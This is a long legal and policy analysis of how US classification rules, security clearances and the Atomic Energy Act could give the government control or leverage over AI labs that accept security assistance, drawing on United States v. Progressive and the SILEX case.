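# Classification of AI Lab Information and Security Clearances as Government Leverage

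## Classified information, clearances and security assistance

In the United States, classified information is information that the law restricts to authorised people because its disclosure could damage national security. A security clearance is the government's finding that a person or company is eligible to receive it. Both developed around weapons, diplomacy and espionage. They now matter to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal the labs' work, and the American agencies that know most about those services classify much of what they know.

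Suppose a lab accepts government help against foreign spies. Officials brief its security team on a hacking campaign, probe its networks with unpublished methods, and advise it on protecting its most valuable files. They ask for no say over the lab's products, but some of what the lab's employees now know is secret by law. Before the lab accepted help, its managers alone decided which employees could read which security documents. Who decides now, and what does the lab lose if officials change their minds about an employee or the whole company?

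Officials control the classified part of an AI lab's work, and that is the part the lab can lose. The effect of losing it depends on how much of the lab's work has come to depend on it. All law discussed here is US law.

The government and AI companies have both shown interest in such help. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a presidential directive for deeper partnerships with AI companies. The AI company Anthropic had earlier pressed for faster security clearances for people in the industry, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND.

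### What a lab has to protect

The most obvious target for thieves is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Whoever holds them can run the model without paying to train it. The weights are files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

Training methods are harder to define. They include the choice of data, the algorithms, the order of the training stages and knowledge of what failed. A rival with enough computers could use them to build a similar model from scratch, and an employee can carry many of them out in memory.

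Sensitive information also includes a lab's security designs, such as where the weights are stored, who can access them, and which alarms go off and when. Mitch and colleagues describe one defence, a cap on how fast data can leave the system, which slows a theft enough for defenders to react. A thief who knew the cap and the alarm threshold could try to stay below both. The RAND researchers therefore say a lab should mark the details of its weight security system as sensitive in their own right.

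Evaluation results record what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. A finding that a model can break into a certain kind of industrial system is useful to the people who defend such systems and to attackers. Security test reports on the lab's own weaknesses are also useful to both defenders and attackers.

An AI lab normally chooses to keep information such as its training methods and model weights secret, using locks, passwords and employment contracts. Its managers can decide to show the methods to an investor or publish the weights. Classification differs from ordinary company secrecy because the company cannot lift it.

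The later arguments use an imaginary lab as an example. It has 2,000 staff, of whom 100 can access the model weights. The other 1,900 write software, run experiments through restricted tools, sell the product and keep the accounts. Some of the 100 are foreign citizens. The lab is privately owned, sells mainly to the public, and had never handled a classified document before it accepted the government's help.

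### How information becomes classified

Executive orders govern the classification system almost exclusively, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). The notable exception is nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data, which has its own statute. A president can therefore rewrite most of the rules below without a vote in Congress.

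The main text is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force when the office that oversees the system last reported on it, in August 2025. It has three levels, ranked by the harm that an official could reasonably expect from disclosure:

| Level | Expected harm to national security |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

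The official must be able to identify or describe the damage and, if there is significant doubt about which of two levels applies, choose the lower one. Some material carries restrictions beyond its level. Information about intelligence sources and methods, for instance, is often kept in separate compartments, and a person with a Top Secret clearance still needs special approval to access one.

Government agencies hold a large body of "controlled unclassified information", which has handling rules but requires no clearance. A lab could receive a good deal of useful advice in that form.

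Original classification is the first decision to keep a piece of information secret. The power to make it belongs only to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials to whom they have delegated it in writing. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), 19 agencies reported only 1,661 delegations: 694 at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential.

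No lab executive belongs to that group. If a government contractor's employee produces something that seems to need classification, the contractor must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A company that is authorised to hold classified information can challenge the classification if it thinks it is mistaken, but the challenge goes to the agency, and any appeal goes to a panel of officials from other parts of the executive branch.

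Derivative classification is far more common than original classification, and anyone with access can do it. A person who summarises, paraphrases or extracts classified information has to carry its status over to the new document. In 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, more than 800 times as many, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The oversight office stopped publishing these totals because the agencies' data were so poor. The ratio is therefore rough, but even with a large error, derivative decisions would still far outnumber original ones.

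For a lab, this is probably the more important mechanism. Suppose an official briefs the head of security on a Secret report about a foreign hacking group. The head of security then writes a memo recommending changes to the building's network and uses the report to explain why. The memo is now Secret too, at least in the parts that draw on the report. The head of security has to mark it, and the lab has to store it on approved equipment, even though no official has read it or decided anything about it. After a few more such memos, the lab holds a set of classified documents that its own staff wrote about its own network.

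### Clearances and need to know

Under the 2009 order, a person may see classified information only if the government has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the particular information.

A personnel clearance is a finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most clearances for industry, sets out the basics in its *FAQs* for company security officers. Investigators look into a person's past, and adjudicators decide whether access is "clearly consistent with national interests". Employees cannot apply on their own; the company decides that a job requires such access and puts the employee forward. Contractors have no authority to grant, deny or revoke a clearance. Foreign citizens are not eligible, though in rare cases they can receive a limited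 authorisation.

A facility clearance is an official determination that a company, rather than a building, is eligible to receive classified information and that its access is consistent with national security. Under the federal rules for contractors, in eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, officials must also find that the access meets a legitimate government need, so a lab cannot simply buy a clearance. The company's key managers need personal clearances as part of the process, a DCSA official told small businesses in DVIDS's *DCSA leader helps small business owners prepare for success with federal contracts*. The Department of Homeland Security runs a separate track for firms in its programme to protect critical infrastructure.

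Work on a classified contract requires both a facility clearance for the company and a personal clearance for the employee, and the two are determined separately. The imaginary lab could hold a facility clearance while only a dozen of its 2,000 employees held personal ones. If it had no facility clearance, it could hire a former intelligence officer who had held a Top Secret clearance for twenty years, but it could not give that officer classified work.

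The need-to-know rule narrows access further, and it is older than the present system. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of nuclear secrecy, traces it to the civilian scientists who organised American weapons research from 1940. They decided that nobody would receive classified information beyond what his own tasks required. The armed services had not imposed the rule; the scientists adopted it largely to persuade doubtful officers that academics could keep secrets. Their organisation's secretary later thought that it had gone too far and wasted time, but had probably made the services readier to share. A lab that asks for classified warnings today enters a similar bargain to those civilians, who accepted limits on what they could tell one another and in return learned things they would otherwise not have learned.

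The modern definition of need to know, set by the Obama administration, is "a determination within the executive branch" that someone requires the information for a lawful and authorised governmental function. Before an engineer at an AI lab can read a classified report, someone with authority from the government must therefore conclude that the engineer's task serves a governmental purpose and requires that report. A lab manager's certainty that the report would improve the engineer's work is not enough, and neither is the report's commercial value to the lab.

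The imaginary lab's head of security might learn from a classified briefing that a foreign intelligence service has found a way into a certain brand of network equipment, and the lab would then replace that equipment. One of the 100 people who can reach the weights is an engineer, a foreign citizen, who designed the system that the equipment served. The lab trusts this engineer with its most valuable possession, but the head of security is not allowed to tell the engineer why the lab replaced the equipment. Mitch and colleagues note in passing that sharing through clearances allows deeper collaboration but "limits internal distribution", and that it requires access to specially secured rooms.

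### Assistance-only arrangements and what they may become

In an assistance-only arrangement, the government helps protect an AI lab but gains no right to use or direct its systems. The lab still owns its models and decides what to train, whom to serve and what to charge. Officials get no copy of the weights and no veto over a release.

The nearest published model is the last of four options in the RAND study. The first three would hold labs to common security standards through legislation, federal procurement or an industry certification body. The fourth leaves labs to regulate themselves and offers them jointly written technical standards, threat intelligence, government teams that attack a lab's network to find its weak points, and background checks on staff. Much of this could happen without giving the lab classified information. Intelligence agencies can prepare a declassified extract,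 known as a tearline, which warns of a threat without revealing how they learned of it. Background checks could also end in advice to the employer rather than a clearance, though Mitch and colleagues say this would need new legal authority.

The RAND researchers rate the voluntary option low on security and say that it places no burden on developers, because firms choose their practices freely. That seems right about the decision to join, but less clearly right about what follows. A lab that accepts classified help must also follow rules about who may read what, and RAND warns that clearance requirements could shut out foreign-born researchers and slow the work. Even if a lab accepts each piece of help freely, it may find after two years that it depends on the help as a whole.

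People disagree about what such an arrangement might become, and those who worry about it often treat three different kinds of power as one.

Information control means that the government decides who may know something or speak about it. This begins with the first classified briefing, even without any abuse, and may remain very limited. If a lab receives four classified threat reports a year, officials control who reads those reports and the memos based on them, and the lab's managers control everything else. The government's control grows if classified details are included in documents that many employees need, such as the design of the system that guards the model weights.

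Leverage is the ability to change a company's conduct by threatening a harm that one can impose or withhold at will. An official with leverage over the lab could say, or hint, that its clearances will be safer if it drops a lawsuit or accepts a certain customer. Information control alone does not give an official this power. If a dozen security staff hold clearances and use them only to read the four reports, losing them would only deprive the lab of those reports, and its managers could ignore the threat. If the system that guards the weights contains classified components, and all 100 people with access to the weights need clearances to work on it, losing the clearances could stop the lab's main work. The threat is also weaker when an official can revoke a clearance only for listed reasons, with a hearing and an appeal, than when the official can do it overnight without explanation.

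Operational control means that the government runs the system or directs those who do. Officials would decide what the model is trained on, who may use it and when to switch it off, or they would hold the credentials to do these things themselves. The government could get this control by contract or by statute without classifying anything. It could also have a great deal of leverage over a lab without having operational control, because a lab under threat can still refuse and accept the consequences, whereas its refusal would not stop officials who had operational control.

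## Which AI lab information can be classified under executive order

If the imaginary lab's head of security bases a memo on a Secret report, the memo is also Secret. But the lab's model weights and training methods did not come from a government report. Whether officials could classify them too depends mainly on one condition in Executive Order 13526, which the Obama administration issued in 2009.

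The order still applied in late 2026. In August, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, signed new appeals procedures. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) cites the order as the source of the rules. None of the later notices ISOO listed, up to November 4, announces an amendment or replacement.

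### The four conditions

An official may make an original classification decision only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has original classification authority.
2. The United States government owns the information, controls it or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government.
3. The information concerns at least one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

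Much of what a lab has reason to protect fits one of the eight subjects. The broadest is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which could include a training method that makes models better at breaking into computers. Another is the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures and protection services that relate to national security. This would cover a list of weak points in a data centre, and an evaluation showing that a model can disable a certain kind of power-grid equipment. The eight subjects also include weapons of mass destruction, cryptology, and intelligence sources and methods. Information that a foreign government supplied in confidence is a separate subject, and officials may presume that disclosing it would damage national security.

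The damage test is also loose. National security means national defence or foreign relations, and officials judge the harm by considering the information's sensitivity, value, utility and provenance. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls the phrase "damage to the national security" vague and most classification decisions subjective. It wants Congress to have a task force define the phrase strictly. Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, but under the same paragraph of the order, this rule creates no rights that a court can review.

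An official who wanted to classify a powerful model's weights could therefore probably show in a page that the weights meet the subject and damage conditions. It would be much harder to show that they meet the ownership-or-control condition.

### Ownership, production and control

That condition appears twice in the order, once as a limit on original classification and once in the definition of "information." The rules on reusing and combining information therefore also apply only to the government's information, so no part of the classification scheme covers a fact that belongs to the lab alone.

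Ownership is the easiest part to check, because a contract will normally state who owns the work. Whether the government produced the information is nearly as easy to check when federal employees did the work alone. Information produced *for* the government clearly includes work that an agency commissions, but the order's text does not mention payment, so unpaid work may also count. Suppose the imaginary lab fills in an agency's security questionnaire for free. It has arguably produced the completed questionnaire for the government, but not the underlying facts, such as the location of its servers, which it already knew. An official might classify the questionnaire, but the lab could still discuss its servers.

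The order does not define "control", the word in the condition that lawyers could disagree about most. On a narrow reading, the government controls information when it has legal authority over who may see it, usually by agreement. The order's definition of "records" supports this reading because it includes a contractor's, licensee's or grantee's files if they are subject to an agency's control "under the terms of the contract, license, certificate, or grant". On a broad reading, any effective power over the information would be enough, such as a regulator's power to block an export or an agency's possession of a copy.

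The narrow reading is more persuasive. The government has some regulatory power over almost every technology, so under the broad reading the condition would exclude almost nothing and serve little purpose. The narrow reading still leaves officials some room to classify lab information. If a lab pays for a security test but signs an agreement that lets an agency decide who sees the results, those results are probably under government control.

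Jimmy Carter's 1978 order gave private researchers clearer protection. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes its rule that officials could not classify a product of non-government research and development unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, or the product incorporated or revealed classified information that its developer had previously received. The Obama administration's rules on original and derivative classification have no equivalent sentence. A government lawyer could argue that officials now need less than a proprietary interest. The lab could reply that the sentence was unnecessary because the ownership-or-control condition already protects independent private work. The lab is probably right about purely private work, but "control" does seem to require less than a proprietary interest.

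In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) find no standing authority for an agency to classify sensitive AI research and think Congress would have to grant it. That fits research a company does for itself, but it is too broad, because the 2009 order already covers research that an agency conducts or commissions. The ownership-or-control condition also does not apply to some private information governed by other statutes, notably nuclear weapons information and inventions in patent applications, on which officials can impose secrecy orders.

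### Eight items from one lab

The table applies the order to eight things that the imaginary lab might hold after a year of government help.

| Item | Can officials classify it under the order? |
|---|---|
| Weights trained with private money | No |
| The training method | No, if the lab developed it independently |
| Weights fine-tuned on classified data under contract | Yes |
| A government threat report | Yes |
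| The lab's own intrusion logs | No |
| Those logs annotated with government indicators | Yes, if the indicators are classified |
| Findings of a joint red-team exercise | Yes for the government's findings, no for the lab's own, disputed for shared ones |
| A security design written with government engineers | Yes for parts that the government wrote or that reuse its secrets, disputed for the rest |

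**Private weights and methods.** If a lab pays for the computers, chooses the data and trains a model for its own business, no agency owns the weights, ordered them or decides who may see them. Officials therefore cannot classify the weights under the order, however much damage a theft would do. If the lab trained the model on a federal supercomputer or with a federal grant, whether officials could classify the weights would depend on the terms of that support.

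A sale to the military makes the question harder. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum, directs agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without federal approval. Suppose the imaginary lab signs such a clause and installs a copy of its weights on a military network. Government lawyers could argue that the copy is now under government control and that the lab's original consists of the same numbers. The lab would answer that the clause governs how one copy runs and gives the government no say over who may see the original. The lab has the better argument, because otherwise any software company that sold a program to the Pentagon on similar terms would risk having its source code classified. But the executive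 order has no rule for identical information that a company and an agency both hold.

The order defines information to include any knowledge that can be communicated, even a training method that exists only in an engineer's head. Such a method cannot be classified under the order if the lab developed it for itself. This holds even if a government laboratory had secretly found the same method first, because derivative classification applies only when someone reuses information that is already classified.

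The lab may have difficulty showing that it developed the method independently, however. If one of its researchers attended a classified briefing on the government's version six months before the lab began using the method, officials could suspect that the researcher had restated what the briefing revealed. The lab's best evidence would be notes dated before the briefing.

**Weights fine-tuned on classified data.** Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower task. In March 2026 The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to access it. Training would take place in an accredited data centre where a copy of a model is paired with the data, according to the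 MIT Technology Review report, also quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

The company would produce the new weights for the government, so officials could classify them if they met the other conditions, even though a person cannot read them. The House Committee on Government Operations describes a comparable case from the 1960s. Conductron, a Michigan company, made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 military aircraft. The tiles themselves were Confidential, apparently because someone who analysed one in a laboratory could have learned how it affected radar. By 1970 Conductron had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap. Melting it would have left residue on the furnace walls with some of the same electrical properties, making the furnace Confidential too. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September.

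Lawyers could disagree more seriously about whether such weights are also *derivatively* classified. The order defines derivative classification as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" already classified information. The US telecommunications agency NTIA describes a model's parameters as encoding what it learned in training, which suggests that the definition fits. Copyright lawyers have a similar dispute. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights can contain a copy of a training text or a derivative work based on it, depending on how much training compresses the text, and treats the legal status of weights as an open question. Secrecy law has its own tests, but the factual problem is much the same. If the model learned only the format of a military report from the classified data, and nobody could extract a secret from the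 weights, it is hard to identify any classified information that the weights restate.

This dispute has little practical effect on the contracted weights, because an official can make an original decision to classify them. It does matter for the lab's next commercial model. If engineers train that model on answers from the fine-tuned one, some classified information might pass into a product with millions of users. In a March notice on AI, ISOO (2026) forbade agency staff to enter classified information into AI systems connected to unaccredited environments. The notice contains no rule on the status of weights trained on such information, or of later models trained on their output. The lab's original weights should be unaffected as long as nothing from the fine-tuned copy is added to them.

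A government threat report is the simplest case because federal employees wrote it and it probably concerns intelligence activities or sources. Giving it to a lab does not declassify it, but the lab's staff can still discuss what they already knew. For example, if they had noticed an intrusion before reading about it in the report, they can describe what they saw, but they cannot reveal that an intelligence agency has confirmed who did it.

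Intrusion logs record the connections, logins and file transfers that staff use to reconstruct a break-in. The lab's computers produce these logs for the lab, so they are unclassified even if they record the work of a foreign spy service. Giving federal investigators a copy should not change the status of the lab's own copy. But if an agency installed and ran the sensor that recorded the traffic, the government would have produced those logs and could classify them.

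Annotating an unclassified log can make the annotated copy classified. Suppose an agency gives the lab 40 classified network addresses that a foreign group uses. The security team searches three million log entries, finds 12 matches and highlights them. The highlighted file is classified because it reveals 12 addresses that the agency has linked to the group. The original log contains the same 12 entries but remains unclassified because it doesn't show which ones matched. The order requires people who reuse classified information to put it in a separate addendum where practicable, so the team could keep its annotations in a small classified file and leave the log unmarked.

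Using the addresses is harder than storing them. The lab would like to block all 40, but a block list on an ordinary firewall would contain classified information. The team might mix the 40 with 5,000 other blocked addresses to hide which came from the agency. One lawyer could say that the list then reveals nothing, but another could point out that "incorporating" classified information is enough under the order's definition, even if no reader can recognise it. The lab would need the agency to declassify the addresses or approve the equipment.

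**Joint work.** A red team attacks a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The White House memorandum lists joint red-team exercises among the possible forms of partnership with willing companies, along with joint security research and better protection for data centres. If government testers in a joint exercise find a weakness with a secret technique, the government produced that information, but if the lab's staff find one with their own tools, the information is the lab's. It is less clear who produced the information when a federal tester notices something odd and a lab engineer spends a week turning it into a working attack.

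The order has no rule for shared production. Officials could say that the government produced the finding, since the order does not require the government to have worked alone. The lab could say that its engineer did most of the work and did it for the lab. The wording slightly favours the officials. If they prevail, the lab may have a flaw in its system that it cannot describe to the uncleared engineer who maintains it. Officials are supposed to prepare products at the lowest possible classification level where practicable, and an instruction to replace a component, without explaining why, would often be enough for the repair.

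A longer document, such as a security design written with government engineers, raises the same question. The engineers may contribute a classified detection method, while the lab's staff describe their own network and add ordinary passwords and locks. Officials can classify the detection method. They have a weaker claim to the network description if it draws on nothing secret, and the lab could argue that a few comments from a federal engineer do not make the whole design a government product. This distinction helps only if people can separate the two parts. If the detection method determines where every server and cable goes, a diagram of the building may reveal the method, and most people who work on the system will then need clearances.

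### How secrecy spreads through a lab's documents

Derivative classification can carry a secret a long way from the document that first contained it. Suppose a Secret report warns that a foreign group enters data centres through the maintenance accounts of a particular cooling company, which also serves the imaginary lab. The secret could travel like this:

1. A cleared security architect writes a requirement that the cooling company's accounts must pass through a monitored gateway. The explanation cites the report, so that paragraph is Secret.
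2. A network designer copies the requirement and its explanation into the design of the system that guards the weights. That part of the design is now Secret.
3. Testers use the design to write a plan that imitates the group's attack. The plan is Secret, and so are any results that describe the attack.
4. A manager uses the results to tell the night shift which alerts matter and why. The night shift now needs clearances, or someone must rewrite the instructions.

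No official has acted since the report. Each author has only followed the rules on reuse, which also require authors to list their sources and apply the longest secrecy period set by any of them. That period is usually up to ten years but can be 25, so a document based on a 2026 report could remain secret until 2051.

Classification stops spreading when an author leaves out the classified part. The network designer could have copied the instruction to use the gateway and left out the explanation. Singling out one cooling company might still hint at the reason, but the lab could remove the hint by sending every supplier through the gateway, at some extra cost.

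Officials can also decide in advance what is classified by issuing a classification guide. The guide lists which details of a subject are classified, at what level and for how long, so that others can apply the decision without asking again. Agencies were using more than two thousand such guides when President Obama signed the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If an agency issued a guide to the protection of AI data centres, a cleared engineer at the lab might have to consult it before writing about the jointly designed system. Engineers might also have to consult a guide before reporting a model's score on the government's classified benchmark, if the guide made such scores secret. A guide still cannot turn the lab's independent work into government information.

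An official may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that no item reveals alone. That association or relationship must meet the order's ordinary standards for classification, so the ownership-or-control condition also applies.

The government can classify a comparison it makes from information that labs supply. Suppose five labs each tell an agency which company makes their door locks, and an official finds that all five use the same manufacturer, so one flaw could open every building. The government can classify that finding, though each lab may still name its own manufacturer. Once the agency has briefed one of the labs on the finding, an employee there who writes "the other four use these locks too" is writing down classified information. An employee at another company who worked out the same thing from trade magazines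 could publish it freely.

Officials cannot classify what a lab compiles from its own facts for its own use. If the lab compiles a dossier at an agency's request, however, officials could argue that it produced the dossier for the government. The floor plan, the guards' shift times and the limit on outgoing data might each be unclassified, while the dossier is Secret because together they show when a thief would have the best chance of success. The lab could reply that it had already connected these facts for its own purposes, and an internal document from before the request would help prove that.

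### What the order's limits are worth to a company

The order restricts officials in several ways, but it gives companies no right they can enforce against the government in court. The value of these restrictions therefore depends largely on whether people in the executive branch take them seriously.

Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If government testers accidentally shut down the lab's computers during a joint exercise, they may not classify the account of the accident to spare their agency embarrassment, though they could still classify the part that describes a secret technique. Officials also may not classify a jointly developed security method to stop the lab from selling it to a favoured contractor's rivals.

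Both bans depend on the official's purpose, which is difficult to prove. An official with both a real security reason and an improper one can record only the security reason, and any evidence of the improper one may be in files the lab cannot read. The bans are more useful as grounds for a complaint, which ISOO accepts from people outside government. Officials who break the rules, even through negligence, can face a reprimand, suspension without pay or the loss of their classification authority, which gives a cautious official a reason to refuse an improper request.

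The protection for basic research is narrow. Officials may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". A mathematical study of why neural networks learn might qualify, but a method for making models better at finding software flaws probably would not, because it is applied work with an obvious military use. A lab does not need this protection for research it did independently and with its own money. The rule matters mainly for work that the government funds or shares, and even then officials can classify the results they are most likely to care about, those that clearly relate to national security.

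The time limits on classification are also little help to an AI company. Information cannot stay classified indefinitely, but a lab may replace its best model several times before a ten-year period ends.

The right to challenge a classification decision is more practical, because it requires no proof of bad motives. The agency must provide review by an impartial official or panel, and its procedures must ensure that individuals who bring challenges suffer no retribution. The order does not mention retribution against their employer. An unsuccessful challenger can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose decisions bind the whole government unless the president changes them. ISOO reported that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. The total includes requests from the public as well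 as challenges from people with access. The August procedures are meant to speed up appeals by having the panel decide similar cases together and return some to the agencies. But a lab that needs to tell its engineers about a vulnerability within a week cannot wait for the panel. The panel also will not consider a lab's appeal while the lab's lawsuit over the same issue is pending.

The ownership-or-control condition is more useful to a company than any of these restrictions, partly because the company can prepare for a dispute over it. Before joint work begins, the lab and the agency can sign an agreement stating that the lab owns what its staff find, that the agency gains no authority over who sees the lab's files, and that government engineers will put classified advice in separate documents. Officials might later dispute what the agreement means, but the lab could point to specific terms.

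The lab would also need someone with authorised access to the information, because only such a person can challenge its classification. The lab's chief executive may not have that access. An uncleared manager could ask for a declassification review, as any member of the public can, but without seeing the document. If officials withdraw the clearance of the employee who objects, that employee can no longer bring a challenge.

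## Nuclear secrets in AI models under the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which governs nuclear weapons information, does not require the government to own or control information for it to be secret, so a lab's independent work is not exempt. Suppose a lab uses its own money to train a model on public texts, and the model works out how a component of a hydrogen bomb functions. The answer may be secret by law before any official knows it exists.

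### What counts as Restricted Data

The Act restricts a category of information called Restricted Data, which it defines as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; or
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Information stays in the category unless officials declassify it or move it to another. AI research with no nuclear content falls outside the definition, although Mark and Scher see the Act as a precedent for classifying such research.

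Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* reports that an early draft would have restricted technical information but not the related basic science. But one witness told senators that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and news of Soviet espionage made Congress more cautious. The final law covered both. The 1954 Act added weapon design to the definition but made declassification easier, because companies needed information to build nuclear power stations. Officials could now release data that posed no "undue risk" to the country's defence, while the 1946 Act had allowed release only if it would have no adverse effect.

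Because Congress put whole subjects into the category of Restricted Data, no official has to decide that a particular fact belongs there. The fact is secret from its origin, whoever discovers it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". Someone without a clearance could create Restricted Data at home and then have no right to keep it. The Act does not forbid creating such information, but it does forbid passing it to people who are not authorised to receive it.

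The Department of Energy, which administers these rules, has made the doctrine less absolute. Under its regulations, people must presume that new information that fits the definition is Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides. The director considers, among other things, whether experts already know the information, whether it would help terrorists or a hostile country build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. As under the executive order, the director may not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The director presumes that detailed weapon designs are secret and that basic science and the general effects of nuclear weapons are not.

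If someone generates the information without a government contract, only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary can classify it, and they must do so in writing, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Energy must then announce the decision publicly, though it can leave out the details.

The statute and the regulations are hard to reconcile. Under the born-secret doctrine, a private discovery is secret at once, but under the regulations the secretary has to make a decision. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* questions whether the Act lets officials leave information unclassified just because they doubt the need for secrecy. A company could argue in court that its discovery was not secret because the secretary had not signed a decision. Publishing before a decision would still be risky, since under the same regulations the company should presume secrecy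 until then. The regulations are also easier to remove than the Act. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating*, a direct final rule, gives them a conditional expiry date, and if they lapsed, the Act's broad definition would remain.

### The crime and the injunction

Under the 2014 edition of the U.S. Code, anyone who has Restricted Data, lawfully or unlawfully, can go to prison for life for communicating, transmitting or disclosing it with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. If the person only has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data for either purpose, the maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both.

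Government contractors face a stricter rule. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* makes it a separate offence for present and former contractors of any federal agency, and their employees, to knowingly communicate Restricted Data to an unauthorised person if they know or have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone expected harm. The wording does not require the contract to relate to the data, so a lab that sells an ordinary chatbot to a farm agency might be covered.

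The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction against a person who is about to violate the Act. This is probably the more useful power against a company that plans to publish information or release a model, because it can prevent the disclosure. To get a preliminary injunction, the government has to show that it is reasonably likely to win, which is much easier than proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

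### United States v. Progressive

The government has gone to court to stop a private party from publishing Restricted Data only once, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political monthly, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and collected public information. The managing editor sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical details.

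Officials concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data at the Secret level, according to the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). They told the editors so by telephone on March 1 and in person on March 2, warned that publication would help other countries, and offered to help rewrite the secret passages. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on March 9 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

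The defendants argued that any diligent person could find the article's information in public sources. The government agreed that some of the facts were public, but said that the danger came from concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this view, knowing which public facts matter and how they fit together can itself be a secret. The physicist Hans Bethe stated in an affidavit supporting the government that the public literature did not reveal the article's design ideas.

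Warren was persuaded that combining facts takes skill. He gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The example is awkward for the government, since nobody would call that issue of the magazine classified, but it shows that a calculation can be secret even when all its inputs are public. Warren also found that some of Morland's concepts were not public, so the case does not establish that a combination of purely public facts is enough.

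Warren wrote that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb, though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide because building the bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry. Only five countries had the weapon at the time. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war, an error no later court could correct.

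The magazine relied on the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that the history described events at least three years old, the government had not convincingly explained the harm, and, most importantly, no specific statute was involved. He held that "communicates" in the Atomic Energy Act includes publishing in a magazine.

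Warren offered to appoint five mediators, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. The parties did not agree, and in late March he issued a preliminary injunction, the first of its kind that he knew of. Morland and the editors had refused security clearances, which would have required them to sign nondisclosure agreements that limited what they could write. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended a closed hearing, but could not tell their clients what they heard there.

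The injunction lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after another publication printed essentially the same information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 without an opinion (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the article appeared in the November issue, according to The Progressive. So no appeals court decided whether Warren was right, and other judges do not have to follow his ruling. The government would also have to overcome the constitutional presumption against prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance.

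### Private discoveries that the government classified

Morland described weapons that the government had already designed. An AI model might also discover something that no government scientist has found, and private inventions are better precedents for that case.

On June 26, 2001, the secretary of energy determined that certain private information about SILEX was Restricted Data. SILEX, short for separation of isotopes by laser excitation, uses lasers to enrich uranium. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, this was the first such decision under a 1998 regulation that requires the secretary's written approval.

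The government had classified private information before SILEX. Secrecy News, published by the Federation of American Scientists, originally called SILEX unique but corrected itself after the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification told it of at least one other case, which involved a similar laser technology. A former director recalled that in the early 1970s the government had considered some of the laser fusion technology of KMS Fusion, a private company, classified. The director added that officials had a long history of telling people in the private sector that their work needed a classification review.

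Officials have often got what they wanted by asking. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then administered the Act, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four stopped. The companies had government permits to see restricted information, so they were less independent of the government than an AI lab that has never handled any.

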